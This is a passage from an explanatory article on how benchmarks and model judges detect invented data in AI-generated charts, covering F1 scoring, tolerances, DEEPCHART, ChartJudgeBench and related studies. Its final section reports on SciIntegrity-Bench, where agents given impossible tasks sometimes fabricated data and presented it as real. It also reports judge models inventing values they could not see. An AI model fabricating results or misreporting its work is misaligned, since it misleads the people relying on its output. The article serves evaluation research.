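In *Fiction vs Friction*, Spivak and Tory (2025) describe the underlying problem as a mismatch in effort. A model produces "fiction", their word for plausible but incorrect output, almost instantly, while verifying it takes a person time and work, which they call "friction". They expect people to skip a burdensome check when a convincing answer is already on the screen. They argue from earlier research and ran no experiment, but the Raiven benchmark gives an idea of the friction. Its three graders judged 400 pages each, 1,200 assessments in all, and found eight pages with hallucinated data.

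Spivak and Tory point out that very different charts can correctly answer the same request, so writing down one correct answer for each task would not make grading automatic. A grader has to work out what each chart shows before comparing it with the data. Spivak and Tory conclude that no single method is enough, and recommend combining benchmarks with audits, displays of the model's uncertainty, and clear procedures for correcting errors.

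Spivak and Tory also see promise in metamorphic testing, which changes the input and checks that the output responds as it should. McNutt and colleagues' tests for mirages use this approach. For the CT scan in the Raiven benchmark, a tester could swap the left and right sides of the file and run the same code again. A picture drawn from the scan would flip, while a synthetic skull would not change. The tester would not need to know what the correct picture looks like. Spivak and Tory caution that such tests can be slow and error-prone and don't cover every kind of mistake. In a table of clinics, for instance, raising one count and checking that its bar grows would not reveal a wrong number typed in for another clinic.

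## Programs that compare plotted numbers with reference data

Irger and colleagues' graders found hallucinated data on 2% to 4% of each general-purpose model's pages, but they could easily have missed a few wrong digits. A program can compare numbers faster, and to the last digit. It needs the values the chart plots and the reference data, which are the correct values the evaluator holds. The user's table serves as the reference for the four clinics, but someone first has to work out the correct answers for any derived values.

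### From code to score

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Run the generated code in an isolated environment. Code that crashes produces no chart and usually scores zero.
2. Collect the values that the chart plots.
3. Put both lists in the same form, so that "1,200" and 1200.0 count as equal.
4. Match plotted values with reference values, allowing a small difference, the tolerance.
5. Turn the number of matches into a score.

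Evaluators collect the plotted values in several ways. When Matplotlib draws a chart, it builds a figure object in memory that holds every bar, line and label. *From Charts to Code* (2025) runs the reference code and the model's code once each and compares the two figure objects. *VisCodeBench* (2026) replaces Matplotlib's plotting functions with versions that also write the x and y values to a file. If a clinic program has fallen back on random numbers such as 14, 18, 9 and 13, the file contains those numbers, whatever the chart's title.

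A program can also recover values from a vector file, which stores a picture as shapes with coordinates. Suppose the axis mark for 0 lies 200 units below the top of the plot and the mark for 20 lies at the top. A bar whose upper edge is 80 units below the top then has the value 20 × (200 − 80) ÷ 200 = 12.

The simplest way to get the plotted values is to have the system save its numbers in a separate table. This works for any chart language, but the table and the chart can disagree, because a model could save the right counts and then draw different ones. None of these methods works on a chart from an image model, because the chart consists only of pixels.

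Rescaling the numbers before comparing them can hide errors or create them. *VisCodeBench* rescales values to run from 0 to 1, using the minimum and maximum along each plot's axes. If a chart doubles every clinic's count and its axis runs from 0 to 40 instead of 0 to 20, Clinic 1's false 24 becomes 0.6, the same as the true 12 on the shorter axis. If Chart A's axis runs from 5 to 20, its correct 12 becomes (12 − 5) ÷ 15, or 0.47, and a design fault looks like a false value. Rescaling both charts by the reference chart's axis would avoid both mistakes.

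The usual score is called F1. It combines precision, the share of plotted values that match a reference value, with recall, the share of reference values that match a plotted one. With *m* matches, *p* plotted values and *r* reference values,

precision = *m* ÷ *p*, recall = *m* ÷ *r*, F1 = 2*m* ÷ (*p* + *r*)

A chart that plots all four clinics correctly scores 8 ÷ 8, or 1. A chart that leaves out Clinic 3 but plots the others correctly scores 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. A chart that plots all four correctly but also includes an invented fifth clinic scores 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. Leaving out a real clinic therefore lowers the score slightly more than inventing one.

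### Which value belongs to which label

A program that ignores labels misses the swap in Chart B. It finds 19, 12, 7 and 15 among the reference values and gives the chart a perfect score. A program that compares each clinic's bar with that clinic's count finds only two matches.

| Check | Chart A | Chart B | Chart C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same total as the table | yes | yes | no |
| F1, ignoring labels | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
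| F1, matching by clinic | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Chart A deserves its 1.0, because only its axis is at fault, but Chart B does not.

Evaluators ignore labels because models format the same data differently. One model may write "Clinic 1", another "clinic_1", and a third may nest the counts under a heading of its own. Tang and colleagues drop labels from the numerical scores in *DEEPCHART* to avoid marking a model down for formatting.

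Ignoring labels also makes chance matches more common. If a checker matches counts by clinic, each random count from the fallback program in the first section has a 1-in-16 chance of being right, so the average score is 0.06. If the checker ignores labels, a true count scores when any of the four random counts equals it. The probability of that is 1 − (15/16)⁴, or 0.23, which is also the average score. Chance matches are rarer with long numbers, such as a company's revenue to the nearest thousand dollars.

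A checker that matches values both with and without their labels can distinguish misplaced values from those that aren't in the table. Chart B's score falls from 1.0 to 0.5 when labels must also match, so half its values are in the table but plotted under the wrong labels. Chart C scores zero both ways because none of its values appear in the table.

*VisEval* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) already matched values with their labels when it tested models on 2,524 requests about 146 databases. Its program saved each chart as a vector file, recovered every value together with its category, and compared these pairs with the reference, regardless of order. If a request didn't specify which variable belonged on which axis, the program also tried the pairs the other way round. Chart B would fail because the pair "Clinic 1, 12" is missing.

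With Matplotlib, the data check found errors in 11% of GPT-4's charts and 20% of Gemini-Pro's. Both models are now far out of date. Few of the errors were probably invented values, because the prompt showed ten sample rows of each table and the code worked on full tables that were already loaded, so the models did not have to type out the data. In one case, GPT-4 counted faculty members twice because it did not remove duplicate rows.

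The reference data can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues took their requests from an older collection, nvBench, and found that one reference value was 1297 instead of 1297.3186 and that another entry was missing the last letter of a manufacturer's name. A program that uses such entries will mark an accurate chart as wrong, so human experts corrected the entries before the test.

### How close is close enough

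Some tolerance is necessary because computers store decimals inexactly and people round numbers. A common measure is relative error, the difference between the plotted and true values divided by the true value. For Chart C it gives these results:

| | True count | Chart C | Relative error | Within 5% | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 12 | 14 | 16.7% | no | yes |
| Clinic 2 | 19 | 18 | 5.3% | no | yes |
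| Clinic 3 | 7 | 9 | 28.6% | no | no |
| Clinic 4 | 15 | 13 | 13.3% | no | yes |

The checker accepts none of the four invented counts with a 5% tolerance and three of them with a 20% tolerance. The wider tolerance would also give the random fallback program an average score of 0.31.

The effect is stronger when a checker ignores labels as well. With a 10% tolerance, a checker that matches bars by clinic accepts only Clinic 2's. Without labels, it accepts three bars, because the plotted 14 can also match Clinic 4's 15 and the plotted 13 can match Clinic 1's 12.

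The right tolerance depends on how the checker obtained the numbers. *PlotGround* (2026), which asks models to read values off published scientific figures, accepts answers within 5% because nobody can read a bar's height exactly. A program that takes values directly from the code avoids this reading error, so its tolerance should be stricter. *DEEPCHART* allows a relative error of only 0.01% and requires an exact zero when the reference value is zero.

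A limit that strict can count harmless rounding as an error. The ratio of the highest to the lowest clinic is 19 ÷ 7 = 2.714286. If the reference holds the unrounded number, a model that stores 2.714 is off by 0.0105%, which just exceeds the limit. Storing a share as 0.25 where the reference has 25 per cent would also count as an error.

### DV-World and its Table Coverage

A benchmark from April 2026 shows how much depends on such details. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DV-World*, set AI agents 260 charting tasks based on real problems from spreadsheet forums and data-science sites. For 130 of the tasks, a program compares the agent's table of plotted data with a table that experts prepared. Fifty of these ask for a new chart in a spreadsheet, and 80 ask the agent to adapt an existing chart to new data in one of five charting languages. The score is called Table Coverage:

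Table Coverage = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ *I*

*N* is the number of non-empty cells in the agent's table. The sum runs over those cells, and *I* is 1 if a cell matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.

The program first pairs columns by their headings, ignoring capital letters and units. If the headings differ, it pairs columns by type, such as numbers or dates. It then compares the values in each pair of columns, counting repeats but ignoring order. This lets an agent sort its table differently without losing marks, but the program doesn't check which row each number belongs to.

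When the tables have two columns, clinic names and counts, Chart B's table scores 8 out of 8 because every entry is correct. Chart C's table scores 4 out of 8, or 0.5, because its four clinic names are correct, even though every count is invented.

Despite its name, Table Coverage measures precision, because *N* counts only the agent's own cells. A table containing only Clinic 2 and its 19 infections scores 2 out of 2. An agent that lists all four clinics correctly and adds a column of correct percentages has 12 cells. If the reference has no such column, only 8 of them match, and the score is 0.67. A low score therefore doesn't show that the unmatched cells are false.

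Meng and colleagues describe the tolerance inconsistently. Their main text allows a small numerical difference for decimals, without giving its size, but their appendix describes comparing values as text, with zero tolerance. It is therefore unclear whether the agents lost marks for rounding.

Table Coverage makes up half the final score for these tasks. The other half comes from a rubric, a list of yes-or-no items that a model judge marks. The rubric covers data as well as appearance. For a chart of age, smoking and medical bills, 4 of the 20 points depend on whether a named group has the right averages and number of people. If two of those groups were swapped, the rubric would catch the error but Table Coverage would miss it. New spreadsheet charts can score only if they use live cell references instead of typed-in numbers.

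These are some of the results, in per cent, for agents that used Meng and colleagues' own tools:

| Model | New spreadsheet charts: coverage | Revised Python charts: coverage | Revised Python charts: rubric | Revised Plotly.js charts: coverage | Revised Plotly.js charts: rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 68.3 | 52.4 | 70.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0 | 68.7 | 42.9 | 61.0 | 16.5 |
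| GPT-4.1 | 29.0 | 33.9 | 41.2 | 74.1 | 25.4 |
| Grok-4 | 22.8 | 59.4 | 48.2 | 62.3 | 27.9 |

Coverage was much lower for new spreadsheet charts than for most of the revised ones. The workbooks were large and untidy, with 11,600 rows on average, and the agents had to decide how to summarise them. Gemini 3 Pro's combined score on the new charts was 36%. People who tried a sample of these tasks, with search engines and AI tools allowed, scored 81%.

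When GPT-4.1 revised charts in Plotly.js, a library for interactive web charts, its tables were far more accurate than in Python, but its charts looked much less like the ones requested. Averaging the two measures hides this difference, giving combined scores of 49.8% for Plotly.js and 37.5% for Python.

The choice of equal weights affects the ranking of models with uneven scores. GLM-4.7 had 32% coverage on new spreadsheet charts but scored less than 8% on each part of the rubric. It ranks eighth of eleven models with equal weights, seventh if the rubric counts for 40%, and ninth if it counts for 60%. The leading models' ranks are the same under all three weightings.

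Meng and colleagues also sorted the agents' mistakes by type. In new spreadsheet charts, data accuracy problems accounted for about half of all errors. For GPT-5.2, 27% of errors involved assigning data to the wrong series, and 5% were mismatched values. Another 13% fell into a category that combines hallucinations with omissions, so readers can't tell from this breakdown how often the agent invented data.

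### DEEPCHART: three stages, three scores

Tang and colleagues built *DEEPCHART* to find out where errors enter a chart. Its 1,482 tasks come from 724 chart requests, many of which appear with both short and long versions of the same documents. Five experts prepared the reference data. For each task, one expert wrote it and another checked its source values, calculations, code and chart.

Tang and colleagues score the Extract, Reason and Visualize stages separately. A model first reads the documents and writes a Python script that contains the source values it has found and the calculations the chart needs. Running the script produces a file with separate lists of source values and derived values. The model then receives this file and writes the code that draws the chart.

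One task is to plot Amazon's cash conversion cycle from 2016 to 2024, which is the number of days a company's money is tied up between paying for stock and collecting from customers. The model has to find figures for stock, money owed and sales in several annual reports, average some of them over each year, convert the averages into days, and combine the results. If each yearly average uses the figures from the start and end of the year, one wrong year-end figure makes two of the plotted values wrong.

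The program gives one F1 score to the list of source values and another to the list of derived values. It collects every number in the model's file and matches each one with at most one reference value, so repeating a correct number earns nothing extra. A missing or unusable file scores zero. The program compares the values before the model writes its plotting code, so a number that changes between the file and the chart does not affect either score.

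The finished chart receives a separate visual score, the share of yes-or-no questions that it passes. One AI model writes the questions from the reference chart, and another answers them by looking at the generated chart. The questions cover the chart type, the layout, legibility, and broad patterns such as which bar is tallest. The model that writes them is instructed to avoid exact values.

The two kinds of score detect different mistakes in the clinic charts. Chart B has a perfect F1 but would fail the question "Is Clinic 2's bar the tallest?", while Chart C would pass it despite an F1 of zero. Failing one question lowers the visual score by only about 0.08 if a chart has about 13 questions, the average in one sample of 180 charts.

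The visual judge seems reliable at answering questions about a chart's picture. It agreed with people on 94% of 2,339 answers about those 180 charts. But the people also saw only the picture, so their agreement isn't evidence that the plotted numbers were right.

### Good-looking charts with poor data

The table shows the average scores of eight models for each type of input. The finance tasks use 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies must submit to the stock-market regulator. The "ecosystem" reports describe start-ups and markets, and the models received the pages of these reports as images.

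| Input | Source F1 | Derived F1 | Visual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers: only the data needed | 0.691 | 0.236 | 0.409 |
| Scientific papers: full text | 0.601 | 0.208 | 0.412 |
| Company filings: only the tables needed | 0.385 | 0.249 | 0.421 |
| Company filings: tables and nearby text | 0.366 | 0.217 | 0.384 |
| Company filings: complete | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| Ecosystem reports | 0.149 | 0.276 | 0.447 |

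For the scientific papers, models found most of the source values but did badly on the calculations. Many of these charts need statistics as well as values taken directly from the source. One compares how much mice of different genetic types prefer sugar water, and requires means, standard errors and p-values, which measure how surprising a difference would be if only chance produced it. A model that leaves out the p-values loses marks even if every number it plots is correct.

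Complete filings caused the sharpest drop in scores, from 0.385 to 0.167 for source values. Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 0.50 to 0.44 and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.48 to 0.42, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus lost more than half their scores. All four open-weight models scored below 0.05.

Part of the reason may be that some models never saw the numbers. The complete filings for a task averaged about 700,000 tokens, and Tang and colleagues truncated any input that exceeded a model's limit. They also suggest that relevant figures are harder to find among hundreds of pages of notes and other tables. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. To save money, they used only 50 of the 290 complete-filing tasks, although these closely resembled the full set in length and difficulty.

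For the ecosystem reports, the average score was 0.447 for visuals and 0.149 for source values. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest visual score, 0.743, but its source score was 0.197. These results support Tang and colleagues' main point that a chart can meet the visual requirements while the data behind it are poor. However, the size of the gap has no exact meaning, because the visual score is the share of questions passed and the source score measures how well values match.

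The visual score can also change while the data stay the same. In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues gave models fixed data and compared charts drawn with Python and with HTML, the language of web pages. Using HTML instead of Python raised the average visual score of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.498 to 0.566 but lowered that of two open-weight models from 0.427 to 0.368.

Missing charts also lower the visual scores because they count as zero. In the ecosystem tasks, 78% of the programs produced a chart. GLM-4.7's published visual score of 0.32 on complete filings is inconsistent with counting missing charts as zero. Only 22% of its programs produced a chart there, so its score should be at most 0.22.

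### Why a low F1 is not a fabrication rate

F1 falls for several reasons besides fabrication, including omitted values, so a source score of 0.149 does not mean that 85% of the values were made up. Suppose a task has 400 source values, the median for the ecosystem reports. A model that lists 40 of them correctly and adds nothing else has put no false numbers in its file, but it scores only 80 ÷ 440, or 0.18. A model that lists 400 values, of which 327 are wrong, gets the same score.

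The ecosystem results suggest that omissions played a large part. Derived values scored 0.276 there, almost twice as much as the source values they were supposedly calculated from. Correct results rarely follow from false inputs, so this gap is easier to explain if models often recorded only some of the source values on the experts' list than if most of the source values were false. Separate precision and recall scores would settle the question, but Tang and colleagues don't report them.

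Selecting the wrong data also lowers the score. In one of Tang and colleagues' failure cases, a model charted the first organisations that a report mentioned instead of the highest-ranked ones. In another, a model given 10-K filings from selected years assumed that each covered only its own year, although a 10-K usually repeats figures from earlier years. A model can make either mistake without inventing a number. A script that crashes before saving its file scores zero, even though no reader sees a false value.

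To estimate fabrication, an evaluator has to trace each plotted value back to its source. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research*, do something close to this for systems that search the web and write illustrated reports. They check every number in a chart against the evidence that the system collected for it. The number, the measure, the unit, the time period and the person, place or organisation described must all match the evidence. Chart B would fail because it plots 19 infections for Clinic 1, while the evidence reports 19 for Clinic 2. Values that the chart leaves out do not affect the result.

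In a typical system that planned its charts before looking for data, 80.8% of the plotted values lacked support, even after the system had checked its own work. This percentage is closer to a fabrication rate than any F1 score is, but it can also include true values from web pages that the system didn't attach to the chart.

Yue and colleagues then tried a stricter check that kept a chart only if the evidence supported all its values. It removed more than three-quarters of the charts. Their own system instead revises the planned chart to fit the evidence. If it looks for ten years of figures and finds only six, it can chart the six. It drops the chart if no version fits.

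## Model judges that look at the picture

A program can compare plotted values with reference data only if it can obtain the plotted values, and it can't obtain them from an image model's chart. Evaluators can instead show the finished picture to a model judge, an AI model that grades another model's output.

Since a plausible false value leaves no trace in the picture, the correct data have to enter the comparison somewhere. Evaluators use judges in three ways, which differ in what the judge receives:

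| Method | What the judge receives | Chart B (two counts swapped) | Chart C (all counts invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | the request and the picture | probably passes | probably passes |
| Questions with known answers | the picture and a question | fails "Which clinic has the most infections?" | passes that question, but fails "How many did Clinic 2 report?" |
| Graph comparison | the picture and a correct chart | two of four data points are wrong | all four data points are wrong |

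### Grading with a rubric

Irger and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the pages in Raiven's benchmark on the same VMPC criteria as the human graders. The model received the prompt, the rendered chart and the rubric, but not the source data. A judge with these inputs can detect that a page is blank or that a requested histogram is missing. It may also detect that a supposed head scan is a smooth artificial shape. But it cannot determine that Clinic 1 reported 12 infections and not 14, or detect a synthetic fallback in the code of a page that loaded the real file.

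Giving the judge a correct example seems to help, though the evidence is indirect. *ChartAnno* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models add notes and highlights to existing charts. Its evaluation uses a correct annotated version of each chart, and the paper reports strong agreement between its judge and people. It contrasts this with AnnoBench, a similar benchmark whose judge has no reference and agreed with people inconsistently. But the two benchmarks use different charts and instructions, and only 28 tasks suited a direct comparison, which Chen and colleagues considered too few.

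### Questions with known answers

An evaluator who has the data can ask the judge questions about a chart and check the answers. Ford, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Charting the Future*, using charts that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, both now long outdated, made from the data in two existing chart collections. UniChart and MatCha, two models built for reading charts, answered questions from the pictures alone. Ford and colleagues compared the answers with the collections' answer keys, which they used in place of the data, and accepted numbers within 5%.

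This method checks only the values that somebody asks about. The sample from the PlotQA collection had about 36 questions per chart, while the ChartQA sample had 1.5. If one bar out of 20 is false, a single question about a randomly chosen bar will miss it 95% of the time.

On PlotQA, MatCha answered 81% of the questions correctly for the original charts and 55% to 62% for the generated ones. On questions that only asked for a value, its accuracy fell from 88% to between 57% and 62%. Two further checks on the ChartQA charts suggest that something other than false values caused these drops. Ford and colleagues examined 204 questions that the judge got wrong for one model's chart and right for the other's. In 44 cases, the chart looked right and the error was the judge's. None of the fault categories was a false value. The most common faults in the charts were overlapping labels (67 cases)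 and badly displayed dates (60 cases), such as a year written as "2024.00".

Two people also rated 200 of the generated charts. GPT-3.5's charts averaged 4.85 out of 5 for whether the plotted values matched the data file, and Llama's averaged 4.75. Many of the wrong answers therefore probably came from design faults that made correct values hard to read.

### Rebuilding the chart as a graph

Goswami, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *ChartEval*, compare a generated chart with a correct one by turning both pictures into graphs, here meaning networks of linked items:

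1. A model reads each picture and writes a chart specification for it, including the title, axes, colours and data points.
2. A program redraws the chart from this specification. GPT-5 compares the result with the original picture and scores the match from 0 to 10. The system corrects its reading until the score exceeds 8 or it has completed three rounds.
3. A program converts the specification into a graph in which the title, each axis and each data point is an item, and links record relations such as which axis governs which point.
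4. The system compares the two graphs.

One of its scores is a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = items in the generated chart but not in the correct one ÷ all items in the generated chart

Suppose the system finds eight items in each clinic chart: a title, a chart type, two axis labels and four data points. Chart C has four false points, so its rate is 4 ÷ 8, or 50%, and Chart B's rate is 25%. A chart with the right counts but a reworded title and reworded axis labels could score 3 ÷ 8, or 38%, which is worse than Chart B's rate. The rate therefore counts harmless differences as well as invented data.

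Goswami and colleagues compared their scores with three people's ratings of 4,000 charts. The hallucination rate correlated with the human ratings at 0.40 to 0.60, depending on the dataset and models. Simply asking GPT-4o to score the generated chart against the correct one gave a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.22. Even a correlation of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variation in the human ratings, so the rate is better suited to comparing systems over many charts than to confirming that a single chart is accurate.

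ChartEval also depends on GPT-4V reading the chart images accurately. In one low-resolution example, ChartEval failed to detect invented and missing data in the generated chart because GPT-4V hallucinated as well.

A user who asks for a new chart has no correct chart to compare it with. Goswami and colleagues suggest comparing data points extracted from the chart with the source data, which would suit this case better, but they tested only comparisons between pictures.

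### ChartJudgeBench

*ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 26 models miss errors in a generated chart when they have a correct chart beside it. Models had drawn the generated charts by writing code. The judges saw images and, where relevant, an instruction, but no data table.

In 1,003 of the tasks, the judge was asked to choose the better of two charts. Wu and colleagues started with good charts and had Gemini 3 Pro add one flaw to each, such as clashing colours, overlapping text or an axis that cuts off the tallest bars. Five experts removed unclear cases. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as correct only if the judge chose the better chart both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first image would score 0%. DeepSeek-VL picked the first image 99.9% of the time and scored 0.2%.

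In the other 650 tasks, the judge had to accept or reject a chart. In 315 of them, a model had tried to reproduce a chart, and the judge compared the result with the original. In the other 335, a model had edited a chart on request, and the judge had to check that the edit was right and that nothing else had changed. For about half the charts in each group, the correct verdict was to reject.

| Judge | Pairs: correct | Reproductions: correct | Flawed reproductions rejected | Edits: correct | Flawed edits rejected |
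|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 75.6% | 57.9% | 79.1% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.7% | 74.3% | 83.7% | 79.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.9% | 71.4% | 81.1% | 69.0% | 54.6% |
| Seed1.6-VL | 64.5% | 70.5% | 83.7% | 70.8% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.6% | 62.9% | 56.1% | 60.9% | 35.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were almost equally accurate on reproductions but made opposite mistakes. Gemini accepted 94% of the good reproductions but also 42% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.2 accepted only 16% of the flawed ones but rejected more than a third of the good ones. GPT-5.2 was therefore much better at catching false charts, a difference the accuracy figures do not show.

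Many of the weaker models accepted nearly everything. LLaVA-Critic-R1, a model trained to criticise other models' output, accepted 98% of the good reproductions and 91% of the flawed ones.

Gemini 3 Pro may have had an advantage in scoring on pairs, because it had created the flaws it was looking for. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on pairs partly reflects the format of its answers, since the scoring program could not extract a verdict from about 10% of them.

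None of the planted flaws is a false value. The "data encoding" flaw removes one data series from the plot but leaves its name in the legend. Gemini 3 Pro detected this flaw in 98.8% of pairs and GPT-5.2 in 82.9%. However, a judge can notice a missing series without reading any numbers, and Chart C has no missing series.

Some of the flawed reproductions contain wrong data, but Wu and colleagues don't report detection rates by type of error. GPT-5.2 accepted a chart in which one panel's data did not match the original, writing that the values "closely match the ground truth with no visible defects". Seed1.6-VL accepted a line with six points where the original had five, and another judge accepted a cluttered reproduction with incomplete data. Judges can also detect such errors, as when Qwen3-VL-32B rejected a chart because its bar heights differed from the original's.

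When judging edited charts, models commonly failed by checking the requested change and little else. Asked whether a legend had moved to the top left corner, Gemini 3 Pro confirmed the move and accepted the chart, even though the legend now covered one of the bars and its labels.

Ten computer science students agreed with the experts' verdicts more often than the best models did, on 95.6% of the reproductions (compared with 75.6%) and 89.3% of the edits (compared with 79.1%). The newest of the 26 models date from December 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may have narrowed this gap.

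### Asking the judge several times

Wu and colleagues also ran some judges up to nine times on the same chart and took the majority verdict. This moderately improved GPT-5.2's accuracy on edits and more clearly improved Gemini 3 Pro's on reproductions. Most open-weight models improved little or became slightly worse.

Majority voting over repeated runs only helps with flaws that a judge catches more than half the time. If a judge catches a flaw in 60% of independent runs, a majority of nine runs catches it 73% of the time. If it catches the flaw in 40% of runs, the majority catches it only 27% of the time, so voting makes a lenient judge more likely to accept the flawed chart.

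Giving the judges examples worked better. When Wu and colleagues first showed each judge four solved cases, Gemini 3 Pro's rejection rate for flawed edits rose from 64.0% to 84.3%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 69.6% to 82.5%. They don't report whether the judges also rejected more good edits, so the judges may simply have become stricter.

### A correlation of 0.924

GPT-4.1's scores for the 400 pages in Raiven's benchmark had a correlation of 0.924 with the human graders' scores (Pearson's *r*, where 1 means the scores rise and fall in perfect proportion). Like the graders' agreement with one another, this correlation is for the whole VMPC score, so a judge could achieve it without detecting any hallucinated data.

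This example assumes, for simplicity, that each of the eight pages with hallucinated data had a single view and that all the other pages that ran were perfect. About 47 pages did not run, so the correct scores are 0 for 47 pages, 0.8 for eight pages and 1 for the remaining 345. A judge that never detects hallucination but grades everything else correctly would give the eight pages 1 instead of 0.8, and its scores would have a correlation of 0.996 with the correct ones. It would also answer the hallucination question correctly for 98% of the pages, because 392 of the 400 contain no hallucinated data.

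The number of hallucinated pages that GPT-4.1 caught would be more useful, but eight pages are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely. Even if it caught all eight, the 95% confidence interval would run from 68% to 100%.

False alarms are also a problem when errors are rare. A judge that catches 90% of hallucinated pages and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about 27 of the 400 pages, and only seven of them would contain hallucinated data. Someone would have to check all 27 against the files.

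Evaluators could make up for small samples by planting errors, as Wu and colleagues did with design flaws. To test a judge on false values, they would change the numbers in several hundred charts by known amounts, mix these charts with faithful ones, and record how often the judge rejects each kind.

### Judges that invent what they read

A judge may also report values that are not in the picture, and it can do so even when it is given no picture. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI reports removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

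A missing detail is harder to notice than a missing image. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models on scientific charts with a single label or number blurred. In 228 cases, the rest of the chart did not reveal what the blurred part had contained. When asked about it directly, GPT-5.2 made up an answer 96% of the time and acknowledged the problem 8% of the time, sometimes doing both. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem 71% of the time. In one chart, GPT-5.2 read a blurred "Academic Funding" as "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the chart.

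The two models described clear charts almost equally well, scoring 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100, but one is far more likely to guess when part of a chart is unrecoverable. An evaluator who chose a judge by its reading ability alone would miss this difference. When models guessed at the unrecoverable parts, they were right only 5% to 14% of the time.

Judges can also go along with a false claim in the question. *ChartHal* (September 2025) tests models on 1,062 questions, of which 823 have no answer in the chart, and the right response to those is to point this out. GPT-5 responded correctly to 34.46% of all the questions when set to reason at length, almost the same as its 34.37% at the normal setting. With the longer reasoning, it scored 71% on ordinary questions but 20% on those that contradicted the chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49% overall.

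Newer models seem to resist false claims better. Oamen and colleagues asked models questions that included a number 20% to 30% away from the plotted value. They gave 1 point for rejecting the number, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for accepting it. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.91 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.75. The charts and scoring differ from those in *ChartHal*, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. GPT-4o marked the answers in both studies, so these tests also depend on a model judge. However, this judge compares texts and does not have to read the charts.

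Given these results, it is safer for an evaluator to ask the judge what value a bar shows and have a program compare the reply with the table. A question like "Does Clinic 1's bar show 12 infections?" gives the judge the expected number and may lead it to answer yes even if the bar stands at 14.

The judge still has to read the bar correctly, and its ability to do so can vary sharply between kinds of chart. In the chart-reading test by Seto and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash answered 94% of questions correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 91% and Claude Opus 4.5 80%. On a question about the value of a single segment in a stacked bar chart, Gemini was right in all 120 attempts and GPT-5.2 Pro in 95%, while Claude was wrong every time. Adding one example question with its answer to the prompt lowered Claude's overall score to 57%. An evaluator should therefore test a judge on correct charts of the same kind, with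 the same prompt, before trusting it to find false ones.

### Charts made only of pixels

Tests of image models tend to depend on judges, because the charts come with no code or plotted data to check. Tang and colleagues' *IGenBench* uses a model to answer yes-or-no questions about infographics. The ten image models passed an average of 39% of the questions and did worst on those about data. Seedream 4.5 passed 61% of its questions and GPT-Image-1.5 passed 55%, but only 6% of Seedream's infographics passed every question, compared with 12% of GPT-Image-1.5's. The rankings can differ because errors spread across many infographics spoil more of them than the same number concentrated in a few. The share of fully correct infographics matters more to a user who needs one chart to be right.

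A lenient judge can make an image model look much better than it is. Suppose half the charts in a set are faithful and the judge makes mistakes as often as Gemini 3 Pro did on the reproductions in ChartJudgeBench. It would pass 94% of the faithful charts and 42% of the false ones, so 68% of the set would pass even though only 50% is faithful.

Image resolution limits how precisely even a perfect judge can read a bar's height. If a plot is 200 pixels high and its axis runs from 0 to 20, each unit takes up ten pixels, and a bar at 14 is clearly taller than a bar at 12. If the axis runs from 0 to 20,000, each pixel covers 100 units. Nobody can distinguish 12,000 from 12,040 by the bar's height, and the only exact number in the picture is the printed label, which the image model also drew and may have got wrong. A judge should read the bar and the label separately and compare each with the table.

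In their evaluation suite for ArtChart, Huang and colleagues score mathematical logic, text accuracy, text layout, aesthetics, instruction following and readability separately, so an attractive chart cannot make up for false proportions. A plain grey chart guides their image model, and an evaluator could lay the finished picture over it to measure how far each bar has moved. This would work without a model judge, but only for systems that draw such a guide first.

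Image models also change faster than the tests. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, eight months after *IGenBench* appeared. Willison (2026) lists its improvements as better instruction following over several turns, faster responses and better preservation of the subjects in reference photos, none of which ensures that the model draws a chart's bars at the right height.

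## Experiments in which the data are empty or missing

The benchmarks described so far give a system real data and look for errors. Other researchers have tested what agents do when the data are missing. If a file has no rows, every value plotted from it is fabricated, so an evaluator can recognise the error without a table of correct answers. The agent can report that it has nothing to plot, make up data and admit it, or make up data and present them as real.

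*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gives AI agents 33 research tasks, each intended to be impossible to finish honestly. The agents are models that work in a loop: they choose an action, see the result, then choose again. They can run code, read and write files, draw charts and write a report, and they can end a task by declaring it done or by quitting with an explanation. The tasks contain eleven kinds of trap, such as an outside service that the agent has no key for, laboratory notes with missing steps, and a data file with no data.

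Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted every task. Yang and colleagues graded the reports by hand, using checklists written beforehand and each run's execution trace, the log of what the agent did. They found misconduct in 36 of 231 runs (16%), and misconduct or other unreliable work in 34%. On the three tasks with missing data, 7 of 21 runs involved misconduct and 17 were unreliable in some way. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often graders agreed.

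These grades are for whole reports. The agents' instructions required figures, so the reports should have contained charts, but the charts were not graded separately.

### A sensor file with no readings

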